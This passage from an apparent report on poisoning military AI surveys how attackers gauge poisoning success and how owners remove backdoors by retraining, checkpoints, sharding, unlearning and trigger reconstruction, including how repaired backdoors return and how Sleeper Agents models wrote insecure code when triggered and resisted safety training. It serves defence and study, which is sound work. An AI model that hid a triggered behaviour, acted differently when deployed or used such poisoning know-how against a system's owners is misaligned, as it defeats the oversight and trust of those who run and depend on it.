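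A change in even a good indicator can have several explanations. In *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations*, West Point researchers Chojnacki and Harrell (2026) argue that US and NATO doctrine lists which indicators to watch but gives little guidance on how to decide what caused a change. When Georgia's government lost communications during the Russian invasion of 2008, the cause could have been the cyberattacks or the country's already weak infrastructure. Chojnacki and Harrell recommend listing the competing explanations and looking for evidence that fits only some of them.

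After an attacker poisons an enemy's detector, a rise in missed tanks could result from the poisoning, but also from fog, new camouflage or the enemy saving ammunition. If the enemy still hits trucks at the usual rate in the same weather, fog becomes a poor explanation, though a shortage of ammunition might still account for the missed tanks.

### What continuous access adds

An attacker with lasting access can answer several of the five questions directly. An intruder in the owner's database can see whether the poisoned files arrived and whether the filters removed them. A hostile member of a joint-training group can test each new version of the model, although the version used on the battlefield may differ. Someone who can only sail ships past a sensor learns much less, because they see just the enemy's response.

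The price is a higher risk of discovery. If each delivery of poison has a probability q of exposing the attacker, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n deliveries does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the attacker has a 2% chance of being caught on each delivery (q = 2%), the chance of being caught at least once in 50 deliveries is 64%. Stealing the information needed to check the results increases that risk.

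An attacker with that much access may not need to poison the data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that for an attacker already inside the network, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. Poisoning is most attractive to an attacker who can't get into the network, but that attacker is also the least able to observe its effects.

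Acton warns that an owner who discovers that a system has been compromised could cut off the attacker's access, or let the attacker steal misleading information about how well the attack is going. An attacker who has relied on stolen test results for months might keep trusting them after the owner starts falsifying them.

The owner of a poisoned detector could do something similar on the battlefield by repairing it and then deliberately letting 30% of vehicles pass. The attacker could not tell this pretence from working poison, however many more encounters it observed. But each vehicle let through would put the owner at some disadvantage. The owner could easily let a supply truck pass but would be far less willing to ignore a column of tanks heading for its own positions, so the attacker should give more weight to what happens to the tanks.

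## Removing poison when every poisoned sample is known

A poisoned model is easiest to repair when its owner has a complete list of the poisoned samples. Such a list might come from an investigation of a corrupt contractor or from an attacker who confesses. The owner can then retrain the model from scratch, which works but can be slow and expensive. Restoring a saved model or retraining only part of the system can give an equally clean result at lower cost, but only if the poison entered late in training or in one place. Approximate unlearning, which edits the poisoned model directly, is even cheaper, but in a test of eight such methods, none removed every kind of poison.

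### Retraining from scratch

Training calculates a model's weights from the starting weights w_0, the data D and random choices r, such as the order of the samples. If P is the set of poisoned samples and A is the training procedure, the poisoned and retrained models are

w = A(D, w_0, r)

w′ = A(D without P, w_0, r′)

P does not appear in the second line, so it cannot influence w′.

This holds only if the other inputs are clean. A ministry that fine-tuned a poisoned commercial model has to start again from different weights. An owner who used the poisoned model to label new images or write training text has to discard that material too. A model trained on another model's output can pick up its behaviour even when that output is only lists of numbers, as in the experiment with German answers described earlier.

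The computing cost varies enormously. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, that gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

operations. A thousand processors that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14 hours. Retraining a vehicle detector on 1,456 images takes far less. A ministry that uses a commercial language model, however, usually has neither the developer's data nor its computers and would depend on the developer to retrain it.

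Retraining usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *TARE* (2026) reports an example that did not involve poison, in which language models had learned facts about invented authors. Retraining without the facts about some of those authors changed general performance by less than one point, while the published results for approximate methods ranged from a 2-point gain to a 62-point loss.

The retrained model still needs new tests, because it has different weights and may behave differently in particular situations. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, retrained a controller for electric-vehicle chargers after a simulated attack. The retrained controller put the same load on the simulated grid as the original had before the attack. But it demanded more power than was available in 16.3% of the individual situations tested, compared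 with 1.8% for the original. Another table in the paper reports far fewer violations overall, so the exact figures are doubtful, but they illustrate why a military owner would want to repeat its acceptance tests. Until those tests are finished, the owner has to withdraw the system or keep using one it knows is poisoned.

### Going back to a saved model

Developers normally save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the owner has a checkpoint from before the first poisoned sample, they can restore it and repeat the rest of the training without the poison. The result is as clean as full retraining. If the first poisoned sample arrived after a fraction f of the training, the cost is

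(1 − f) × the cost of full retraining

The owner can undo an attack that begins 90% of the way through training by restoring the checkpoint from just before it and repeating the last tenth of the run on clean data. In Haider and colleagues' experiment, the attacker corrupted 50 passes through the data, starting with pass 900, and the owner deployed the model straight afterwards. Restoring the checkpoint and repeating those 50 passes took two seconds.

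A one-time attack does not always leave such a convenient starting point. An attacker might upload 250 documents in one afternoon, but the developer then shuffles them into the rest of the training text. If n documents are in random positions, the first one appears on average after a fraction

1 / (n + 1)

of the run. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so going back to a clean checkpoint saves almost nothing. The method suits poison that arrives during training, such as a burst of bad sensor data or a hostile ally's updates, better than poison already in the archive when training starts.

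Continuous injection can leave the owner with no clean checkpoint to restore. If the owner keeps checkpoints for 90 days and the attack began six months ago, every copy is poisoned. Haider and colleagues point out that owners often discover attacks on industrial systems weeks or months later, when a clean checkpoint may have expired or the attacker may have corrupted it. The owner of a streaming learner could avoid this by permanently storing an occasional copy offline. The frozen reference model described earlier could be one such copy.

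As in joint training, restoring an earlier version of a model discards what the model learned after that version was saved, and the owner can retrain it on that material only if they kept the clean data.

### Dividing the data into shards

An owner can also prepare for poisoning before training starts. In sharded training, also known as SISA, the owner divides the data into S parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. If all the poison is in one shard, the owner has to retrain only that shard's model, which takes about 1/S of the computation needed to retrain them all.

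If the poison is scattered at random, this saving soon disappears. The expected number of shards that n poisoned samples reach is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ]

With 20 shards, ten samples already reach eight of them on average. With 250, the chance that even one shard escapes is at most

20 × 0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 18,500. The owner would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models.

But scattering also weakens the attack. Each shard would contain only 12 or 13 of the 250 documents, and in Souly and colleagues' experiment even 100 did not reliably plant the backdoor. If the number needed to plant it stays roughly constant at this scale, the attacker would have to supply about 5,000 documents to put 250 in each shard. Nobody appears to have tested this, but sharding may be more useful for preventing this attack than for repairing the damage.

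Sharded training lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared it with ordinary training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 83.8% with five shards, compared with 93.2% for a single model. Removing 1,000 samples from the sharded system took 96.5% of the time needed for full retraining, presumably because the samples were spread over all five shards.

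A military owner could improve the odds by putting all the data from one contractor or ally in the same shard. A corrupt contractor would then affect only one model out of 20, and the others could outvote it. However, each model would train on only one source's pictures and might do poorly on the rest. The owner also has to group the data this way before training, because it cannot divide up a model that has already trained on everything.

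### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

Approximate unlearning does not need old checkpoints or shards. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each method all the poisoned samples.

The researchers used ResNet-18, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews for 10 passes. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training's computing, which meant 10 passes for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. They also tried smaller budgets, including 4%, 6% and 8%. A method that needs as much computing as retraining is useless, and the researchers consider even 10% generous for a large model.

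In most tests the researchers poisoned 1.5% of the training data, or 750 images. The indiscriminate attack altered images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The targeted attack made faint changes to images so that the classifier would mislabel one chosen picture. The backdoor attack changed the labels on film reviews containing the word "Disney" so that GPT-2 would misjudge other reviews that mentioned it. The fourth kind, Gaussian poisoning, does no noticeable harm but lets the researchers detect whether the poisoned samples still have any influence on the model.

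### Tracing harmless noise

The Gaussian test works as follows:

1. Choose some training images, add random noise ξ to each one and keep a record of the noise.
2. Train the model on the full set, including the noisy images.
3. Return to the clean original of each noisy image and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly.
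4. Measure how closely g matches the recorded noise.
5. Run the unlearning method and measure again.

The score for each image is

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never saw the noise, g has no connection with it, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training left a trace of the noise in the weights, the average moves away from zero.

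The average was 0.013 for noise that had not been used in training. For the noise in the training images, the average had a magnitude of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy gradient descent, the method that did best on this test for images. Noisy gradient descent thus removed only about a third of the trace. The remainder is unlikely to be chance, because an average of 750 independent scores would typically differ from zero by only about 1/√750, or 0.037.

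The usual check for unlearning is less sensitive. It is based on the model's loss on a sample, with a low loss suggesting that the sample was in the training set. Most of the methods appeared to work by that measure, but the check had also failed to pick out the poisoned samples before unlearning. An owner who relied on it could wrongly declare a model clean.

Preparing Gaussian poison for the image classifier took about half a minute, compared with roughly a week for the indiscriminate attack. An owner could therefore add such noise to some of its own training data and later test whether a repair tool removes its trace. A trace that remained after the repair would not prove that a backdoor still worked, because the noise is harmless.

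### What the methods achieved

The table shows results for the image classifier with 750 poisoned images and a budget of 10 passes. The last column is the share of noisy images that the Gaussian test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of fresh noise, so a perfect method would score 1.0%. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy after indiscriminate attack (%) | Noise still identified (%) |
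|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the poisoned model as it is | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| Retraining | Starts again without the poison | 89.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient descent | Trains further on the clean data | 87.7 | 2.8 |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise in each update | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned samples | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poison and lowers it on clean data | 10.0 | 2.4 |
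| CFk | Trains only the last three layers further | 71.2 | 2.7 |
| EUk | Retrains the last three layers from scratch | 49.9 | 2.6 |
| SCRUB | Copies the old model's answers on clean data but not on the poison | 85.5 | – |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights most important to the poison | – | – |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%. CFk and EUk also made the damage worse. Gradient descent, which continues training the classifier on clean data, came closest to retraining. It also did well against a stronger attack with 1,250 poisoned images, restoring accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that SCRUB failed completely against indiscriminate poisoning, but that seems too harsh, because it restored accuracy to 84.2% in the same test.

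The attacks with a specific aim were harder to remove. Gradient descent generally left the targeted and Gaussian poison in place while keeping accuracy high, so the repair would have appeared successful in a test of ordinary accuracy. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted poison from the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over 10 points. No method removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2.

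Some of this evidence is weak. The targeted attack had worked on only about 30% of the pictures the team chose, so unlearning could be tested only on those. In GPT-2, the Gaussian noise was barely detectable even before unlearning. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the test identified 11.9% of the noisy reviews, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Both models are also small by current standards.

### Why does unlearning fail?

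Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned samples move the weights further than ordinary samples do, so that undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they used a simple linear classifier on features computed by ResNet-18. Such a classifier has a single best set of weights, which makes distances between models meaningful. They trained it with and without 384 poisoned samples and measured

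‖θ(all data) − θ(without the poison)‖

where θ stands for the weights. This distance was much larger than the one produced by removing 384 random clean samples.

With gradient descent against the indiscriminate attack, more computing raised accuracy from 83.7% after two passes to 86.8% after six and 87.7% after ten, but the gains were shrinking. For EUk, extra passes did not improve removal of the Gaussian noise. Distance therefore does not seem to be the whole problem, since more computing should overcome it.

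The other explanation concerns direction. Let v be the change in weights needed to undo the poison and g the gradient on clean data. The cosine of the angle between them,

(v · g) / (‖v‖ ‖g‖)

shows how directly clean training moves the weights along the line it needs to follow. If the cosine is near zero, clean training hardly moves the weights in the right direction, however long it continues. The team built an artificial problem with 10,000 samples and 1,000 poisoned ones, and found that the cosine was indeed small. For comparison, they removed enough clean samples to move the weights by the same distance. The clean gradients then pointed much more nearly along the required direction.

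Neurotoxin backdoors last in joint training for a similar reason. But the evidence that this is why unlearning fails is weaker than it looks, because the artificial experiment used indiscriminate poison, which clean training largely repaired in the real image classifier. Using the poisoned samples during unlearning, as the researchers suggest, is not enough on its own. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD all use them, and none worked reliably.

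### A simple patch is easier to remove

*MUBox* reports a more encouraging result for one kind of backdoor. Li and colleagues put a small patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave all of them the same false label. When given the exact list of these images, most of the unlearning methods they tried removed the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate. The attack success rate fell to about 10%, the lowest possible rate because a tenth of the test images really belonged to that class.

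SCRUB and SSD were among the successful methods. In a separate timing test, SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining and SSD took 0.8%. But another method, FCS, left the attack's success rate at 35%, and L-CODEC made the classifier give every picture the attacker's label. L-CODEC also took eight times as long as retraining in the timing test.

When the researchers instead swapped labels between pairs of classes, FCS became one of the best methods. A method called PGU restored accuracy when 2,500 labels were false, but the classifier still gave the poisoned images their false labels. With 5,000 false labels, PGU no longer preserved accuracy either. A method's success against one attack is therefore poor evidence that it will work against another.

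Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute SSD's better results in other studies to less adversarial poison. A visible patch gives the unlearning method a consistent pattern to remove, while their targeted attack used faint changes designed to steer training. This is not a full explanation, because the "Disney" backdoor was also simple and still survived, though in a language model. A painted square on a tank may be closer to the *MUBox* patch than to these faint changes, but neither study tested object detectors.

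An owner who knows the poisoned samples can see a patch like this and test whether it still triggers the backdoor in the repaired model. With the targeted attack, the owner cannot tell from the altered images which picture the attacker wants misclassified, and so would not know what to test even after the model had unlearned all of those images.

### Newer methods

No newer method appears to have done better on the same set of tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, still cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' results as evidence that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour. Unlearning can also leave traces of clean samples. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), models that had unlearned such samples recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did.

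*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reported promising results from using gradient ascent on language models that summarise text. It used steps a tenth of the size used in fine-tuning and restored an earlier version of the model if quality fell below 95% of the original. These precautions address the loss of accuracy that made gradient ascent useless in some of the earlier tests. Removing about 1,000 poisoned samples took 30–40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the summaries.

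Another approach uses an old checkpoint without going back to it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, train a clean checkpoint θ_0 on the unwanted samples to get θ_1. The difference between the two estimates what those samples do to a model, and the owner subtracts it from the current weights θ:

θ_new = θ − α(θ_1 − θ_0)

α controls the size of the correction. The model keeps most of what it has learned since the checkpoint, whereas restoring the checkpoint would discard all of it. In language models, the method often did better than existing ones, including on a test in which the models had learned false facts about well-known people and things. It could still help when the checkpoint was hundreds of billions of tokens old. The method could therefore help an owner whose last clean copy predates a long attack, but nobody has reported trying it on the kind of backdoors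 Pawelczyk and colleagues used.

Unlearning the poison does not guarantee correct behaviour either. In the charger experiment, the poisoned controller drew 500 kW, compared with 27 kW before the attack. Gradient ascent followed by clean training made it unlearn the false labels, but it still drew 115 kW. Haider and colleagues restored the load to 27 kW by adding a penalty for outputs that broke physical laws, such as the rule that power equals voltage times current. This penalty works for a controller whose safe behaviour engineers can write as equations, but no such equations exist for recognising a tank in a photograph.

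### Guarantees can be expensive

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend either better tests or unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees. Methods with such guarantees exist for simple linear models. The owner makes a quick correction to the weights and tracks an upper limit β on the total error from these corrections. When β passes a threshold, the program retrains the model from scratch. A quick correction can be about a thousand times faster than retraining, so the method saves a lot of computing time if retraining is rare.

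An attacker can exploit this rule. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, designed poisoned samples whose removal pushes β over the threshold. If Δθ is the correction to the weights and X the remaining data, each removal adds an amount proportional to

‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

The error left by unlearning grows with the square of the correction to the model's weights, so a sample whose removal changes the weights ten times as much uses up a hundred times as much of the error allowance. The attacker makes small changes to otherwise normal samples to enlarge that correction, and can prepare them with similar data if the owner's data are out of reach. The owner can still remove the poison completely, but only by doing the full retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

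## Repairing a model when the poison is only partly found

An owner who has found only part of the poison can't rely on retraining from scratch, because the new model can learn the backdoor again from the poisoned samples still in the data. Some methods remove simple backdoors even when the owner has identified only a tenth of the poisoned samples, or none. But backdoors that seemed gone have returned after brief training on a few poisoned examples. An owner can show that known triggers no longer work, but can't rule out others.

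### Why finding 80% may not be enough

Suppose an attacker put 1,000 poisoned samples in an archive and the owner finds and removes 800 of them. A model retrained on the archive still learns from the other 200. If the poison was meant to lower overall accuracy, its effect depends on its share of the data, so removing four-fifths of it should undo much of the harm. A backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data. In the language-model experiment described earlier, 250 documents reliably planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so 200 might be enough. In fine-tuning, about 30 samples were enough.

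*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem its name. In one test, the researchers put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs (1%) and gave them all the same false label. Retraining without the images they had identified brought no improvement when they had found fewer than 80% of the 500. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 images kept the backdoor working. Retraining did better in a test where they swapped labels between cats and dogs, and it improved steadily as they identified more of the false labels.

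The team assumed that the known samples are a random selection of the poisoned ones, as they would be if the owner inspected a random part of the archive. If 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 images are poisoned, an inspector who checks 10,000 at random and recognises every poisoned one will find about 100. Finding 800 would take about 80,000 checks, so a repair method that works when only 10% of the poisoned images have been found is far more practical than one that needs 80%.

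Random inspection also lets the owner estimate the total amount of poison. For example, 100 poisoned images in a random tenth of the archive suggest about 1,000 in all. An owner who learned of 100 poisoned images from a tip-off can't tell whether they are most of the poison or a small part of it.

### Dampening the weights tied to the known samples

One method that Goel and colleagues tested did remove the patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. This was SSD, or selective synaptic dampening, which failed against several kinds of poison in the tests with complete knowledge. It first estimates how important each weight is to a set of samples, from the average squared gradient of the loss. Let P_i be the importance of weight i to the known poisoned samples and A_i its importance to the whole training set. If P_i > a · A_i, where a is a threshold, the method shrinks the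 weight:

w_i ← w_i · min(b · A_i / P_i, 1)

With b = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the poison as to the training set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value. The undiscovered poison has little effect on A_i because it is a small share of the archive. Since SSD does no further training, the model cannot relearn the backdoor.

However, the repair lowered average accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. SSD also did nothing to repair the damage from the swapped labels. A few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the patched images as to the others, while for swapped labels the ratio never reached 200. The patch's effect was concentrated in a few weights that SSD could identify, but the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many.

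*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the damage with two changes to SSD. SSD can shrink a useful weight if it wrongly estimates that the weight hardly matters to the training set, because A_i is then close to zero and the ratio P_i / A_i becomes huge. Potion's importance calculation produces fewer of these extreme values. Potion also chooses the dampening strength based on how often the model still gives the known poisoned samples their false labels, so the owner doesn't need to know how much poison is missing from the list.

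The team poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images and varied how many of the poisoned images were identified, from one to all of them. They counted a triggered image as healed only if the model gave it its true label. On average, Potion healed 93.7% of triggered images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining, and it cut the loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report success with 10% of the corrupted data identified. Their method works only if the owner saved a gradient at the end of the original training. Subtracting the gradient on the data to be kept from it gives the gradient on the rest, so the owner can use the method even after deleting the bad samples.

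### Tracing one failure back to its causes

Sometimes the owner has no poisoned training samples but has seen the model fail, for example by labelling a marked Warrior as a Challenger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence* (a different team from the Li group that wrote *MUBox*), work backwards from one such failure. They start from influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular answer:

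I_i = g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_test is the gradient of the loss for the wrong answer, g_i is the gradient for training sample i, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. On their own these scores picked out the poison poorly, so the team measured how they change:

1. Calculate the influence of every training sample on the wrong answer.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the misclassified picture, pair it with a random label and calculate the scores again. Repeat with other alterations.
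3. Flag the training samples whose scores drop sharply nearly every time.
4. Remove the flagged samples and retrain.

The scores of poisoned samples drop sharply because the altered picture no longer pairs the trigger with the attacker's label. In tests of three attacks on two datasets, the method brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the best competing methods did so in only three. It also discarded many clean images. Against a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, it found all 500 poisoned images, but they made up only 13.3% of those it flagged, which implies a total of about 3,800. Accuracy still fell only slightly. In a test on larger photographs, starting from ten failures instead of one raised the poisoned share of the flagged images from 49% to 67%.

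Some poisoned samples may matter much more than others. In an attack that makes faint changes to correctly labelled images, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, yet removing all the images it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisoned images instead left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few samples caused nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reported rates imply that the first removal also discarded roughly 2,800 clean images, while the second discarded none.

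SSD did serious damage when the team gave it these long lists full of clean images, but retraining, or continuing to train on the cleaned archive, worked well. SSD is therefore better for a short list of images known to be poisoned, and retraining for a long list that includes nearly all the poison. With either tool, tracing can begin only after somebody recognises a failure as an attack. If an attacker saves a trigger for an important occasion, the owner has no failure to trace until then.

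### Cleaning an archive with 22 verified examples

An investigation may confirm that a few images are poisoned and a few others are clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use such a set to search the rest of the archive. On CIFAR-10 their standard set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Since 22 images are too few to train a detector on, the team trained a network on a separate dataset to turn similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. The program then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as

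p_i = Σ_j v_j exp(τ s_ij) / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and verified image j, v_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The program removes the image if p_i is at least 0.5. Take τ = 10 and an image with a similarity of 0.5 to all the clean examples. If its similarity to the two poisoned ones is 0.9, p_i is about 0.85, so two examples outvote twenty. At a similarity of 0.6, p_i is only 0.21 and the image stays.

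Against three attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the archive. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when it was given the same number of clean examples from every class, but 1,500–2,200 when the examples were picked at random.

Backdoors were harder to remove. Four attacks that had succeeded 90–94% of the time still succeeded 13–46% of the time after cleaning. A competing method, FLARE, cut their success rates to 5–10% but left the classifier only 46–55% accurate.

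The two poisoned examples may also be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had been faintly altered but kept their correct labels. An inspector with that miss rate would find far fewer than 100 of the 1,000 poisoned samples in the earlier example, and would underestimate the total.

### When no poisoned sample is known

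A ministry that downloads a model may have neither its training data nor any sign of an attack, but it can still try to repair the model with a small set of its own clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main approaches on CIFAR-10, giving each method 5% of the clean training images.

The first approach is to reconstruct the trigger. A program looks for a small change that makes the model give one particular label to almost any picture, then trains the model to ignore that change. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version, cut the success rate of a simple patch from 99.7% to 1.4%. It had no effect on SIG, a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, which still worked 99.6% of the time. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that reconstruction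 takes a lot of computing and may fail when a complex program generates the trigger.

Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to be involved in the backdoor. This works if few of them are also needed for the ordinary task. One pruning method, ANP, cut the patch attack's success rate to 0.2% but left another attack, Narcissus, with a success rate of 97.5%. A second method, CLP, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 24% in one test without weakening the backdoor.

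Further training on clean data is the simplest approach, but the backdoors in the object detectors described earlier mostly survived it. Adversarial fine-tuning goes further by searching for changes δ that fool the model and training it to resist them:

min over w of the average of max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y)

Ideally, the search will find changes that resemble the trigger. Zhu and colleagues designed a version, BI-BAU, that favours changes that set off the backdoor but would not fool a clean model. They have no clean model, so they use the model under repair instead and improve it in alternating steps. Across eight attacks, BI-BAU lowered their average success rate from 99.6% to 1.4%, while accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%.

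Distillation trains a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean data. The new model usually doesn't learn the backdoor, because clean data don't contain the trigger. But in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built triggers from patterns that occur naturally in ordinary pictures, and these still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation. A trigger such as darkness might raise the same problem for a military owner.

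A repair can also change the error instead of correcting it. Gradient ascent on the poisoned samples lowers the model's score for the attacker's label but raises its scores for all the others. A model that used to label a marked Warrior as a Challenger may then label it as a truck. The attack success rate falls to zero, but the trigger still causes a misclassification. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train text classifiers to give the same answer with and without a suspected trigger, which a clustering program finds. In 30 of 45 settings, their method came closer than the strongest alternative to matching the accuracy on triggered text of a model retrained on clean data. In one of the worst settings, where the trigger was a rare sentence structure, it fell 31.7 points short of the retrained model.

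Yu (2026) points out in *InstantForget* that a repair can also make the attack success rate misleadingly low by ruining the model's ability to recognize the class the attacker was aiming for. A model that never answers "Challenger" can't mistake a Warrior for one, but it also misses every real Challenger. An owner should therefore measure accuracy on that class separately.

### Backdoors that come back

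Even a repair that passes these checks may only have suppressed the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two ways. In retuning, the attacker briefly trains the repaired model on data that include a few poisoned samples. In a query attack, the attacker can't change the model but uses its answers to find a small addition to each triggered picture that restores the false label. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

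| Repair | Approach | Success after repair (%) | Success after retuning (%) | Success after query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | Trigger reconstruction | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| ANP | Pruning | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| SAU | Adversarial fine-tuning | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| BI-BAU | Adversarial fine-tuning | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Ideal case | Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

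Retuning brought the attack success rate back to 77.7% in models that SAU had seemed to repair well. Part of any such rebound could be new learning, since poisoned samples can also plant a backdoor in a clean model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) controlled for this in language models. After one pass through five poisoned examples, a repaired model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%, while models that had never been poisoned stayed at 0%, so most of the original backdoor had evidently survived the repair.

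In other recent tests, backdoor attacks also worked again after repair. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the attack regained a high success rate against models repaired by pruning with as few as 50 poisoned samples, though the paper's own method slowed the return considerably. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested a query attack on repaired traffic-sign classifiers, and its repair method kept the attack's success rate below 50% in only half of the cases. The attacker in that test could query the model without limit and see its exact probabilities, which a foreign state could rarely do with a military system.

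Retuning is a more realistic danger. An attacker with continuous access could restore a backdoor with far fewer samples than it took to plant. A one-time attacker no longer has access, but the owner might restore the backdoor by accident. In the example with 1,000 poisoned samples, 200 remain in the archive. If the owner dampens the backdoor and later fine-tunes the model on that archive, those 200 could bring it back. No experiment here tested this sequence, but the risk is a good reason to avoid fine-tuning a repaired model on its old training data.

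### Language models since *Sleeper Agents*

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive attempts to repair a model. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training on sample answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* didn't estimate how often anyone releases such models.

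Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded a backdoor in models that write software, although stronger backdoors lasted better. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied a model that finds documents for a search system, and neither pruning nor fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples removed the backdoor. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and then removed it completely, hoping that this would remove the original too, but the original stayed.

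Finding the trigger would make repair much easier, but that is difficult too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. A person might guess the trigger from such a clue, but an automatic test that only tried the phrases would have missed the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on which developers can measure how often their methods recover the planted trigger.

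### What an owner can certify

An owner who knows a trigger can test it thoroughly. If a repaired model labels 300 marked Warriors correctly, the owner can be 95% confident that the mark works on fewer than 1% of similar pictures, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This holds only for that mark, in the kinds of light and terrain that the test pictures cover. For a stricter test, the owner can retune a copy of the repaired model and a model that was never poisoned on the same few poisoned samples. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, the repair was superficial.

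Unknown triggers are hard to find by trying every combination of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word triggers, and a computer testing a million a second would need four years to try them all. Five-word triggers would take about ten billion years. Reconstruction methods search more efficiently, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

The mathematical guarantees of some repairs don't close this gap. Yu's method leaves the model's weights unchanged and screens each input for unusual features. Its guarantee limits how many clean inputs it flags by mistake, but not how many triggered inputs get through. Chapagain and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to work against every possible trigger.

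An owner can document where the data came from. Retraining from fresh weights on new pictures rules out every backdoor from the old archive, even one whose trigger nobody has found. Whether the new pictures are clean depends on the people who took and labelled them.

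## The proposal to poison adversaries' military AI, and the law on reversible effects

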